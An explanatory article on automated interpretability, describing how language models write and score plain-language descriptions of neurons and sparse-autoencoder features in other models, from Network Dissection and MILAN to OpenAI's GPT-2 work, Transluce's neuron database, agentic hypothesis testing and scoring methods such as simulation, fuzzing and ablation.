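# Explaining neuron activations in plain language with a model, and extending the method to whole patterns of activation

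## Neurons, activation vectors and the idea of describing them in words

Automated interpretability uses one AI model to describe, in ordinary words, what the internal parts of another model respond to. In its most common form, a language model receives passages of text that strongly activate one small unit of the model under study, called the target model, and writes a short description of what the passages share, such as "names of months". Researchers first tried automated interpretability on networks that process images, and since 2023 they have applied it to language models on a large scale. The method describes one unit at a time, but a language model has many thousands of units at work on every word, so a good deal of later research has tried to describe the activity of many units together.

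### What a language model holds in its layers

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. Almost all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers and pass the list through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Many researchers picture this process using the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), in which each token has a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds the result of its computation back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's starting list and whatever the layers have added so far.

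A layer has two parts. The attention part copies information from one token's stream into another's, which is how the processing of "it" can depend on a noun ten words earlier. The other part works on each token separately and consists of neurons. In the basic design a neuron multiplies every number in the stream by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function, often one that turns negative totals into zero:

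activation = f(w · x + b)

Here x is the residual stream, w is the neuron's list of weights and b is a constant. The result is one number for each token, called the neuron's activation, and the neuron "fires" on a token when this number is large. The model learns w and b during training, so no programmer decides what the neuron should detect.

The stream holds hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports 86,016 neurons in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, which is 14,336 per layer.

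An activation vector is the full list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. It may be the residual stream at that layer or the outputs of all the layer's neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so processing 1,000 tokens produces 32,000 residual-stream vectors.

If each neuron in a layer is an axis, an activation vector is a point in a space with thousands of axes, and one can measure how far the point lies along any line through that space, not just along an axis. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a direction as a linear combination of the neurons in a layer. For example, adding 0.6 times one neuron's activation to 0.8 times another's gives one number per token, just as a single neuron does. A neuron is itself a direction, with a weight of 1 on that neuron and 0 on all the others.

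Neurons are arguably special among directions because the function f acts on each of them separately. The individual numbers of the residual stream are not special in this way, since rotating the whole stream and adjusting the weights that read from it and write to it to match would not change anything the model does.

### Why words, and why not by hand

An activation vector is exact but unintelligible to a human reader. A sentence describing it loses some of that precision, but a person can search for it, doubt it and test it against new text. When OpenAI introduced its work on the subject in May 2023, it gave safety as a reason. It said that it might be hard to detect from a model's outputs alone whether the model relies on biased rules of thumb or engages in deception, and that examining the model's internals might reveal this.

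People have done this examination themselves. Olah and colleagues report thousands of hours of studying individual neurons, largely in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. They assembled seven kinds of evidence that one family of neurons detects curves. They generated images that excite the neurons as much as possible, collected photographs that do the same, drew artificial curves, and rotated the photographs until one neuron stopped firing and its neighbour started. They also worked out from the weights how the neurons detect curves, checked which later neurons use the result, and set the weights of a replacement by hand.

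Nobody can apply such a high standard to every neuron in a language model. The version of GPT-2 that OpenAI chose has 307,200 neurons. At ten minutes per neuron, far less than the curve detectors took, one person would need about 25 years of full-time work. GPT-2 is also far smaller than the models now in use.

### From fixed labels to open descriptions

The first attempts to automate the job were on image networks. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used images in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of 1,197 concepts appears, such as lamps, wheels, textures and colours. For each unit, they took the places where its activation was in the top 0.5% and compared them with the marked area for every concept. The score was the area shared by the two regions divided by the total area they covered together. If the best concept scored above 0.04, the unit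 counted as a detector for it. This threshold is lenient, but the ranking of networks stayed stable when the researchers changed it.

Human raters judged labels for units that people had already found interpretable. In the last convolutional layer of one network, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by other people. In the first layer, where units respond to simple colours and textures, they accepted 37% and 82% respectively.

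In the same paper, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of that last layer, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of all the old ones. With a compensating rotation after it, the network would classify images exactly as before, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. In that network, at least, single neurons matched far more distinct concepts than arbitrary directions did, which is the best early argument for describing individual neurons.

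A fixed list has an obvious weakness: a unit that responds to something missing from the list gets a poor label or none. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) replaced the list with free text. Its method, MILAN, represents a neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions marked. The researchers showed such sets for about 20,000 units to people, three to each set, who wrote down what the regions had in common. They trained a captioning model on the answers. For a new neuron with image set E, MILAN looks for the description d that gives the highest value of

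log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

The first term is high when a person looking at these regions would probably write d. The second, with a weight λ of 0.2, lowers the score of phrases that people would write about almost any neuron, so that a specific phrase can score higher than a vague one. On one test network, MILAN's descriptions scored 0.38 for textual similarity to human ones, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.24 for Network Dissection. MILAN also made mistakes, such as leaving cupcakes out of its description of a neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes.

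On 9 May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) extended the work to language models, proposing in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* that GPT-4 do the whole job. Nick Cammarata, who had worked on the hand study of InceptionV1, had the original idea. The project needed no purpose-built captioner because GPT-4 could already read examples and describe what they had in common. OpenAI released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons but called the descriptions imperfect.

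Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) have since applied the approach to biological neurons. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, they had Gemini 3.0 Pro describe neurons in the visual cortex of macaques, then generated new images from the descriptions. In the visual area V4, 96.1% of neurons responded more strongly to images made to excite them than to 95% of natural images, though these responses came from a computer model of the neurons, not from living animals. The descriptions were less good at capturing what suppresses neurons in V1, an earlier area that handles edges and fine patterns.

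### Neurons with several meanings

The dog-and-cupcake neuron is not an isolated case. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to excite it contain cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but nothing that unites them, which suggests that the neuron is not detecting a hidden resemblance. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. OpenAI listed them among the limits of its method because a short description may not be able to cover everything they respond to.

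The leading explanation for why training produces neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts is superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. This is plausible because many neurons share the same space. Elhage and colleagues point out that at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the neurons that have already written to the residual stream outnumber its dimensions by about a hundred to one. There is also some room for the extra concepts, because although a space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to each other, the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n.

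Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed the effect in a very small network, which they trained to compress five artificial concepts into two numbers and then recover all five. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Rare concepts are seldom present together, so the network can tolerate the overlap. The researchers did not know how far this would apply to real networks. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) claimed to show the first case in a real language model. Many neurons in an early layer respond to "social security", and each also responds to many other things, but a weighted sum of them picks out the phrase because their other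 meanings do not coincide.

Superposition is one explanation for the observation that neurons are polysemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes a possible case of polysemanticity without superposition, in which a network has fewer concepts than neurons but represents them in directions that don't line up with individual neurons. A commenter on the essay adds that a unit may look polysemantic only because the observer lacks the concept it tracks. For example, someone who has never studied thermodynamics would see a unit that tracks entropy respond to both warmth and the mixing of gases, and would conclude that it has two meanings.

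Researchers again disagree about how common polysemantic neurons are. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, still call polysemanticity widespread. In the same month Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred neurons are enough to control how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects, and that neurons do as well in this respect as the units researchers designed to replace them. Shilov and colleagues report that Cammarata now thinks much apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons generalising across related patterns. If this is right, single neurons deserve better descriptions than they have had, though the difficulty discussed next would remain.

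### One number or a pattern

A model might use a layer of two neurons to represent three concepts. Concept A at full strength produces the activations (1, 0), so neuron 1 fires and neuron 2 does not. Concept B produces (0, 1), and concept C produces (0.7, 0.7). When concepts occur together, their activations add up. Someone who studies neuron 1 will find texts about A and texts about C among its strongest examples, and will correctly label it "A or C". For the same reason, they will correctly label neuron 2 "B or C".

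Suppose a token gives the reading (0.7, 0.7). This may be C at full strength. It may also be A and B together, each at strength 0.7, since 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.7 × (0, 1) gives the same two numbers. It may also be a mixture, with C at any strength c between 0 and 1 and A and B each at 0.7 × (1 − c). The labels for the two neurons can't be used to tell these cases apart, however carefully they are worded, because every case gives the same reading.

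In the reading (0.7, 0), neuron 1 has the same activation as before, and its label still allows A or C. But C would have made neuron 2 fire too, so the two numbers together mean the answer must be A at strength 0.7. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) describes a similar code for coloured shapes, in which two neurons firing together stand for green although neither means green by itself.

Even the whole vector (0.7, 0.7) is not quite enough to tell whether C is present or A and B are present together. One also has to know how often A and B occur in the same place. If they hardly ever do, C is a much better guess. The example exaggerates the ambiguity because C sits at 45 degrees to both A and B, whereas directions in a space of thousands of dimensions can overlap far less. Real networks still have this ambiguity whenever several concepts are present at once. Elhage and colleagues note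 that a single activation vector can then have multiple possible reconstructions.

Researchers have tried three ways of extending a method made for one number at a time to explain a pattern. One is to keep the method and look for a better unit than the neuron. For example, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe directions found by a sparse autoencoder. This is a network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. In the example, it would ideally supply three units, for A, B and C, and would represent (0.7, 0.7) as C because that takes one direction instead of two.

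A description can also cover a group of units. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons, each in a different layer of Llama-3.1-8B, that together promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so the function belongs more to the group than to any single neuron.

The most radical approach trains a language model, called a verbalizer, to take in the whole activation vector and write about it, rather than about separate units. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares verbalizers that answer questions about the vector with verbalizers that write a text from which a partner model has to rebuild it.

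## How a language model writes a description of one neuron

Later work has kept the basic procedure that Bills and colleagues introduced for GPT-2. A language model, called the explainer, describes each neuron based on the passages that activate it most strongly. Most later improvements change the evidence the explainer gets or the number of attempts it has.

Neuron 8883 in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of Meta's model, is a good example. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) published some of its excerpts and five attempts to describe it. They work at Transluce, a research lab that has released descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in this model.

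### From a corpus to a phrase

For GPT-2, OpenAI used short random excerpts from the model's training data, though accounts of the numbers differ. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, give 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens, of which the explainer saw the top five, while Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give 50,000 and the top 20. Choi and colleagues were studying a chat model, so they combined a million recorded conversations with 10 billion tokens of web text, and put the standard opening of a Llama chat before every web passage. The choice of corpus matters because researchers can't use it to discover that a neuron responds to something the corpus doesn't contain.

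The target model processes every excerpt, and the program stores the neuron's activation at each token. It then ranks the excerpts by their highest activation. Unlike neurons in the basic design, Llama's neurons multiply two weighted sums of the residual stream, and their activations can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Choi and colleagues therefore rank the excerpts once by their highest activation and once by their lowest, and write a description for each ranking. For one neuron, the most negative excerpts mention Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest, while the most positive ones mention the eastern Sierra and the East Coast.

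The top positive excerpts for neuron 8883 have no subject or language in common, but all of them contain the letters "ab". A notice in capital letters tells shareholders that they will be "ABLE" to obtain a free copy of a document, and a software bug report has the status "CLOSED NOTABUG". An Italian sentence about black holes contains "stabilito", and a Russian sentence about data sets contains "наборов", which has the same two letters in Cyrillic.

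The explainer's prompt marks where the neuron fired in these excerpts. OpenAI put each token on its own line, followed by its activation on a scale from 0 to 10. Choi and colleagues leave the text intact and put double curly brackets around the tokens with high activations. The prompt also contains instructions and at least one worked example. *Few-shot examples for generating and simulating neuron explanations*, a file in OpenAI's published code, has an example made from film reviews. In one review, "disappearing" has an activation of 2.83 and the end of "reappearing" has 4.24, while nearly every other token is below zero. The example gives the explainer this answer to imitate: "present tense verbs ending in 'ing'".

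The explainer wrote these five descriptions of neuron 8883. Each score measures how well another model can predict the neuron's activations from the description alone, and 1 would be perfect.

| Description of neuron 8883 | Score |
|---|---|
| word fragments "ab", "stab", "LAB", "CAB", "aty", "НАБ", "EB" | 0.86 |
| tokens with specific capitalized letters, especially "A", "B" | 0.28 |
| mentions of stability, reliability, or questions about the quality of something | 0.08 |
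| specific delimited terms, particularly technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| specific terms related to technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |

Only one of the five attempts found the pattern. The description about stability probably comes from words like "stable", which contain the right letters, but it describes their meaning instead of their spelling. The phrase "delimited terms" seems to describe the brackets in the prompt, which have nothing to do with the neuron. A procedure that made only one attempt would have kept whichever description came first.

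Sometimes the explainer finds no pattern. For one GPT-2 neuron on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts such descriptions, GPT-4 Turbo wrote that "no specific pattern or word" activates it.

### What to show the explainer

OpenAI found that strongly activating excerpts work better than random ones, according to Atkinson and Feucht. This is unsurprising, since most neurons rarely fire on random text. Excerpts can also come from the whole range of strengths at which a unit fires. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI compared these options on features, which are the directions a sparse autoencoder has learned. Descriptions based only on the strongest excerpts were too narrow to cover weaker activations, and descriptions based on a sample spread evenly across the range scored higher. The scoring excerpts also came from the whole range, so the test somewhat favoured the even sample. Choi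 and colleagues used only the strongest excerpts, but they have seen model behaviours that depend on weaker activations, and their descriptions might not cover those activations.

Including exact activations in the prompt apparently makes weaker explainers' descriptions worse and doesn't help stronger explainers much. Lee and colleagues compared OpenAI's list of tokens and numbers with simpler formats, the best of which was the plain text followed by a list of the most strongly activating tokens. This format needed 959 tokens per prompt instead of 2,338. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, it raised the average score from 0.17 to 0.21, and when five of the researchers rated descriptions without knowing which format had produced them, the average rating rose from 3.5 to 4.3 out of 5. With GPT-4 there was no significant difference. Choi and colleagues also got lower scores from the numbers than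 from brackets when they used GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model.

A more serious omission is near misses, which are texts that resemble the strong excerpts but don't activate the neuron. OpenAI's format rarely includes them, although most tokens in an excerpt have an activation near zero. EleutherAI discusses a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". All its strong excerpts contain "stop", so an explainer could easily write just "the word 'stop'". An excerpt about a bus stop, where the feature doesn't fire, would show that this description is too broad. Leo Gao, who discovered a "don't stop" neuron during the OpenAI project, was also the first on Bills and colleagues' team to notice that the descriptions were too broad.

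Choi and colleagues use text that doesn't activate the neuron only when they choose between finished descriptions. They test each description on the 20 excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly in a separate part of the corpus, and on five random excerpts. The random excerpts penalise very broad descriptions, which falsely predict activation there, but they are unlikely to include a related case, such as a bus stop, that would reveal a slightly broad one.

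To look for near misses directly, OpenAI asked GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples to a description, measured the neuron's activations on them, and had GPT-4 revise the description based on the results. This raised the scores.

OpenAI and EleutherAI both found that more capable explainers also write better descriptions. Asking explainers to reason step by step did not help. In EleutherAI's tests, it led them to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer descriptions. Choi and colleagues found that both step-by-step reasoning and additional worked examples lowered the scores, and suspect that the explainer's attempts became too similar to each other. These experiments used Llama-3 70B and GPT-4o mini, which are far behind current models, so the results may be out of date. Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*, a prompt for stronger explainers, already has fewer instructions and examples.

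### Several descriptions for one neuron

In NeuronScope, which Liu and colleagues built for polysemantic neurons, an explainer first lists every plausible trigger in the excerpts that strongly activate the neuron. The system then splits the list into single conditions, groups those with similar meanings, and writes a description for each group. Another agent revises each description about five times, using all its earlier versions and their scores, and further rounds improve it little.

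The system found about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, but only two or three in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, smaller models from Google and Alibaba. Revising the descriptions raised scores by roughly 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama. The scores before and after revision both used separate descriptions, so the increase measures only the benefit of revising them, not the benefit of splitting the description.

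### Many attempts and a trained explainer

A single attempt at describing a neuron can turn out badly by chance, so Choi and colleagues used a method called best-of-k selection. The explainer writes k descriptions of the neuron, each from a different prompt containing 10 to 20 of the strong excerpts. A scoring model then picks the description that best predicts the neuron's activations on other excerpts. As k increases, the average score of the chosen description rises quickly at first and then more and more slowly. A power law fitted to the results for up to 25 attempts correctly predicted the results for up to 50.

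They then had GPT-4o mini write 50 descriptions for each end of 2,000 neurons, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) to produce the winning description directly from the excerpts. The original GPT-4o mini would need about 150 attempts to match what the fine-tuned version achieves with 50. To build the public database, they ran the fine-tuned version 25 times for each end of every neuron, which cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that they trained on some of these descriptions did slightly better than the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, so a small model can learn to describe the neurons of a model its own size.

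One of the researchers, who had scored best of four human annotators, also described 100 neurons by hand. This took six hours, and the annotator could test different wordings with the scoring model. On new excerpts, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55. But Choi and colleagues had trained their scoring model on automatic descriptions, which may have favored the automatic ones here. When they repeated the comparison with a larger model without this training, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.38 and the human ones 0.34, and the automatic description scored higher for 65 of the 100 neurons.

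The automatic method had 25 attempts at each neuron and the person about three, so the comparison is weak evidence of which is better at spotting patterns. It suggests that choosing among many attempts can make an inexpensive explainer about as good as a careful person with less than four minutes per neuron. Both kinds of description were tested mostly on strong excerpts, and a description can do well on them and still be wrong on other text. For example, Choi and colleagues mention "bible" neurons that also fire on text unrelated to the Bible.

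### Describing what a unit does to the output

All these methods describe what makes a neuron fire, but not how its firing affects the rest of the model. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. Its firing might cause later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might be used to count sentences, and a description based on excerpts would be the same in both cases.

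Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested two ways of describing a unit by its effects. When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed vector v, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. At the end of the network, the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by a matrix W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The method they call VocabProj applies the same two steps to v alone:

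token scores = W · LayerNorm(v)

Here LayerNorm is the rescaling. The explainer receives the 50 highest-scoring tokens, which the neuron promotes most, and the 50 lowest-scoring tokens, which it suppresses most. This method takes a single matrix multiplication and no corpus, but it doesn't account for what later layers do with the neuron's contribution, and it works less well in early layers. The alternative, TokenChange, holds the neuron at a high activation while the model processes 32 short random passages, and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores change most.

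One example is a feature that fires on business phrases about winning and bidding. An explainer that read its excerpts wrote that it relates to "bidding and offers within a competitive context". But the feature promotes the tokens "war", "wars" and their equivalents in other languages. Together, the excerpts and the promoted tokens suggest that the feature helps the model complete phrases such as "bidding war" and "trade war", which neither would reveal alone.

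To see how general this is, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran two tests on 2,560 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the input test, a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not. The description passes if the first five activate the neuron more on average. In the output test, Llama writes text while the neuron is held at a high or strongly negative activation, and does the same for each of two random neurons. A judge model then picks which of the three sets of text matches the description. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

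| Source of the description | Passes input test | Passes output test |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest excerpts | 85.6% | 36.9% |
| Transluce's database | 89.8% | 39.0% |
| VocabProj | 71.2% | 45.8% |
| TokenChange | 74.0% | 43.8% |
| Excerpts, VocabProj and TokenChange, joined together | 84.9% | 44.6% |

Transluce's descriptions are the best guide to what activates a neuron, but they are only a little better than guessing at what the neuron does. Output-based descriptions do better on this second test but still fail more than half the time. Some of these failures may be due to the test itself, because a single neuron changes the residual stream only slightly and its influence on a few lines of text is hard to see. Combined descriptions do almost as well as the better kind on each test, and they seem the sensible choice for changing a model's behaviour.

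Outputs can also help when the excerpts make no sense. The explainer found no pattern in one EleutherAI feature that fired on prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation marks. The feature promoted tokens such as "her", "she" and "herself", and the explainer could revise its answer after seeing them. EleutherAI saw no significant improvement on average from adding promoted tokens, but its scores only tested predictions of when a feature fires, so a correct statement about the feature's effects could hardly raise them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used output-based descriptions to find inputs for 576 of 1,850 features that had never fired on the usual corpus. It has since become common to give the explainer promoted tokens. Neuronpedia added them to OpenAI's prompt in May 2025, and its *np_max-act-logits* shows the explainer the ten most promoted tokens along with 24 tokens of text around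 each peak.

These methods have trouble with units whose effects do not correspond to words, such as those that track position in a text. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) adapted the same idea to image models in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*. They gave a model that accepts images a blank white picture, added one feature's direction to its internal activations and asked what it saw. For one feature, the images that activated it most strongly produced the description "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while the blank picture produced a description of dense, thin branches with berries. The bird was in the images only because birds sit on branches. The blank picture usually gave worse descriptions than the images did, but adding the direction while the model looked at the images that most activated the feature gave better descriptions than either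 method alone.

### Agents that test rival descriptions

A researcher unsure whether a neuron responds to birds or branches would look for a picture of a branch without a bird. MAIA, a 2024 system for image networks, let a language model run such tests. According to Atkinson and Feucht, GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could view images, had tools to retrieve the images that activated a neuron most strongly, generate new images and edit them. The model measured the neuron's responses and used them to plan the next experiment. On artificial neurons whose correct descriptions were known, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of MILAN, the earlier captioning method, and slightly preferred them to descriptions written by people.

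MAIA was not very reliable. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reran it with a newer OpenAI model, and the first run left about 30 neurons without a description. MAIA did not work at all with the open models of the time, because they failed to write working code and lost track of the images.

For language models, an agent in *SAGE* (2025) proposes several hypotheses about a feature, each with cases that should activate it and cases that should not, and checks for gaps and contradictions before it concludes. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built a similar system with several agents in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*. For every hypothesis, an agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the unit and 12 similar ones that should not, and runs them through the target model. The system ranks the hypotheses on seven measures, and the agent looks at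 where each did worst and writes a revision. If two hypotheses with different meanings do about equally well, the system reports both and marks the unit as polysemantic.

In one case, the first description of a feature was "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". Prompts based on it activated the feature no more than the control prompts did. The explainer had apparently noticed the subject of the excerpts but overlooked the language. All four revisions added that the text had to be informal French, and the best one produced a difference of 2.5 standard deviations between prompts and controls. However, prompts based on another revision with almost the same wording did slightly worse than their controls, so with only 12 prompts on each side, the result depends a lot on which prompts the agent happens to write.

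Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised description ranked first for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% with GPT-4o mini. These results are weaker than they look, because each original description competed against four revisions, and if all five were equally good, a revision would win 80% of the time. By this standard, Gemini and Claude gained almost nothing, and GPT-4o mini's revisions were on average worse than its first attempts. The whole loop costs about 34 times as much as a single attempt, though with GPT-4o mini that is still less than a cent per feature. The loop's clearest advantage is that it keeps a record of the tests each description passed or failed.

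Most of these experiments used features, but Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also tried 14 neurons from a small model trained on Python code. The descriptions correctly predicted the neurons' responses to 75% of test prompts on average. The system also found two of the four neurons that other researchers had identified in this model by hand, in under two minutes instead of about a day. The model's designers had forced most of its weights to zero, which gives its neurons much clearer meanings than those of an ordinary model like Llama.

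## How a description is scored

The scores in the last section, such as 0.86 for the word fragments with "ab", come from simulation scoring, which Bills and colleagues introduced along with the descriptions. A language model called the simulator reads the description and some passages that the explainer has not seen. It predicts the neuron's activation on every token in the passages, and the score is the correlation between these predictions and the true activations.

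### Predicting activations from the description

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, repeated OpenAI's procedure with an open model and gives the details. In the faster of two versions, the simulator's prompt contains the description and a whole passage in which every activation is unknown. At each token the simulator assigns a probability to each number from 0 to 10, and the prediction is the average of these numbers weighted by their probabilities. A program then pools the tokens from all the passages and computes

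r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²]

Here a is the true activation on a token, p is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages over all tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Suppose a neuron responds to mentions of Canada, and the test text has six tokens:

| Token | True activation | Predicted from "mentions of Canada" | Predicted from "country names" |
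|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| France | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Canada | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| of | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Peru | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Canadian | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The true activations average 3, and so do the predictions from "mentions of Canada". The formula gives these predictions a score of 108 / √(110 × 108), or about 0.99. The predictions from "country names" average 6 and score 54 / √(110 × 108), or about 0.50, because the simulator predicted that the neuron would fire on France and Peru.

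Without France and Peru, both descriptions lead to the same predictions (0, 9, 0, 9) and score about 0.99. The description "country names" is still just as wrong, but the text contains no word that exposes the error. So whether simulation scoring catches an overly broad description depends on the test text.

OpenAI reported scores on two kinds of text. Random passages are the less biased sample, but Atkinson and Feucht point out that most neurons fire so rarely that a few random passages provide little information about them. OpenAI therefore also used "top-and-random" text, which mixes passages that activate the neuron strongly with random ones. The random half rarely contains near misses, such as the bus stop in the last section. EleutherAI points out that a simulator can therefore predict activation on every "stop" and still get a high correlation for the "don't stop" feature.

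Bills and colleagues take a score of 0.8 to mean that a description accounts for most of a neuron's behaviour on the text that activates it most. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to 64% of the variance, which is consistent with this. But the score doesn't measure whether the predictions are the right size. A simulator that predicted 1 instead of 9 for "Canada" and "Canadian" would still score 0.99, because multiplying all the predictions by a positive number, or adding a constant, leaves the correlation unchanged. The score also doesn't measure what causes the neuron to fire or how its firing affects the rest of the model, so a description with a high score may fail on unusual text.

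A high score also doesn't guarantee that a person would understand the description the same way the simulator does. OpenAI used GPT-4 both to write descriptions and to simulate the neuron's activations from them. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) argue for using a different model for each step, because a single model could write descriptions in a code that people can't understand, or misunderstand a concept the same way in both steps, and still score well. OpenAI recognized the first risk and checked that people also preferred the higher-scoring descriptions.

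### Cheaper tests

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the simulator has to produce a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues replaced it with yes-or-no questions about whether a feature is active. They argue that this loses little information, because a sparse autoencoder's features are zero on nearly all text, so their activation varies mostly between "off" and "on".

In detection scoring, a language model reads the description and five excerpts at a time and predicts which excerpts activate the feature. For example, given the description "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position", the scorer should accept an excerpt about the Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. The score is usually balanced accuracy, the average of the share of activating excerpts that the scorer accepts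 and the share of other excerpts that it rejects. Guessing gives 0.5. The scorer doesn't have to identify where in an excerpt the feature fires, so a description can score well even if it names the wrong word, as long as it captures the right kind of text.

In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the scorer judges whether all the marked tokens fit the description. In one example, marks around "tight end" are correct, but marks around "about" in a sentence on offensive line coaches are not. Fuzzing is easier than simulation because the tokens to judge are already marked. One feature that fires on parts of web addresses scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing scorer only had to tell marked links from other marked text, while the simulator had to predict which parts of a link would activate the feature.

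Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn the description and the excerpts into lists of numbers, as a search engine might do with a query and documents, and then measures how similar each excerpt is to the description. It needs no answers from a language model. The score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen activating excerpt ranks above a randomly chosen non-activating one. This works for topics but less well for grammar. For a feature that fires on the word "plus", a description about conjunctions and logical operators scored 0.73 on simulation and 0.43 on embedding, because sentences containing "plus" can be about anything.

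Surprisal scoring uses the fact that language models assign probabilities to text. For an excerpt x and a description z, the scorer computes

log p(x | z) − log p(x | "Various unrelated sentences")

A good description should improve the scorer's predictions of activating excerpts more than its predictions of other excerpts. The score is again an AUC. The method depends on how well the scorer adjusts its predictions to a description. Its scores have the lowest rank correlation with simulation scores of any of these tests, at 0.15 compared with 0.75 for fuzzing.

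Paulo and colleagues also had people rate 81 descriptions against a total of 700 excerpts. The costs below assume 100 excerpts per feature, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer for every method except embedding.

| Score | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, whole passage at once | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
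| Embedding | about $50 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | – | 0.34 |

Simulating one token at a time costs $18,700. Researchers have to use this slower method when a model's provider doesn't reveal the probabilities for tokens in the prompt.

Fuzzing and detection are the most informative scoring methods for the compute they take, and using both is more useful than using either alone. For example, one feature fires on phrases such as "is needed" and "is technically correct", and its description mentions verbs that link a subject to additional information. The description scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. It identified the right words but was too vague about their contexts, so the scorer accepted ordinary sentences that contained "is".

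Another option is to have a model write new text from the description and count how often the unit fires on it. Several of the agents in the last section did this. The test catches descriptions that are too broad, because a model told only "the word 'stop'" will write many sentences without "don't" or "won't", and the unit does not fire on those. It can miss descriptions that are too narrow, because if the description mentions only "don't", the model may never write "won't stop", and the score will not reflect the omission.

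### Scores that change what the model does

All these tests compare a description with the unit's activations. Ablation scoring, which Bills and colleagues regarded as the gold standard, also takes account of how much the activations matter to the target model. The program replaces the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions, lets the rest of the model run, and measures how far its next-token probabilities move from the original ones. It does the same with the neuron held at its average activation:

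ablation score = 1 − (average change with simulated activations) / (average change with the neuron at its average)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, measures the change. A score of 1 means the predictions could replace the neuron without changing the output, and 0 means they are no better than a constant. Unlike correlation, ablation depends on the size of the predictions, so the program must rescale them first.

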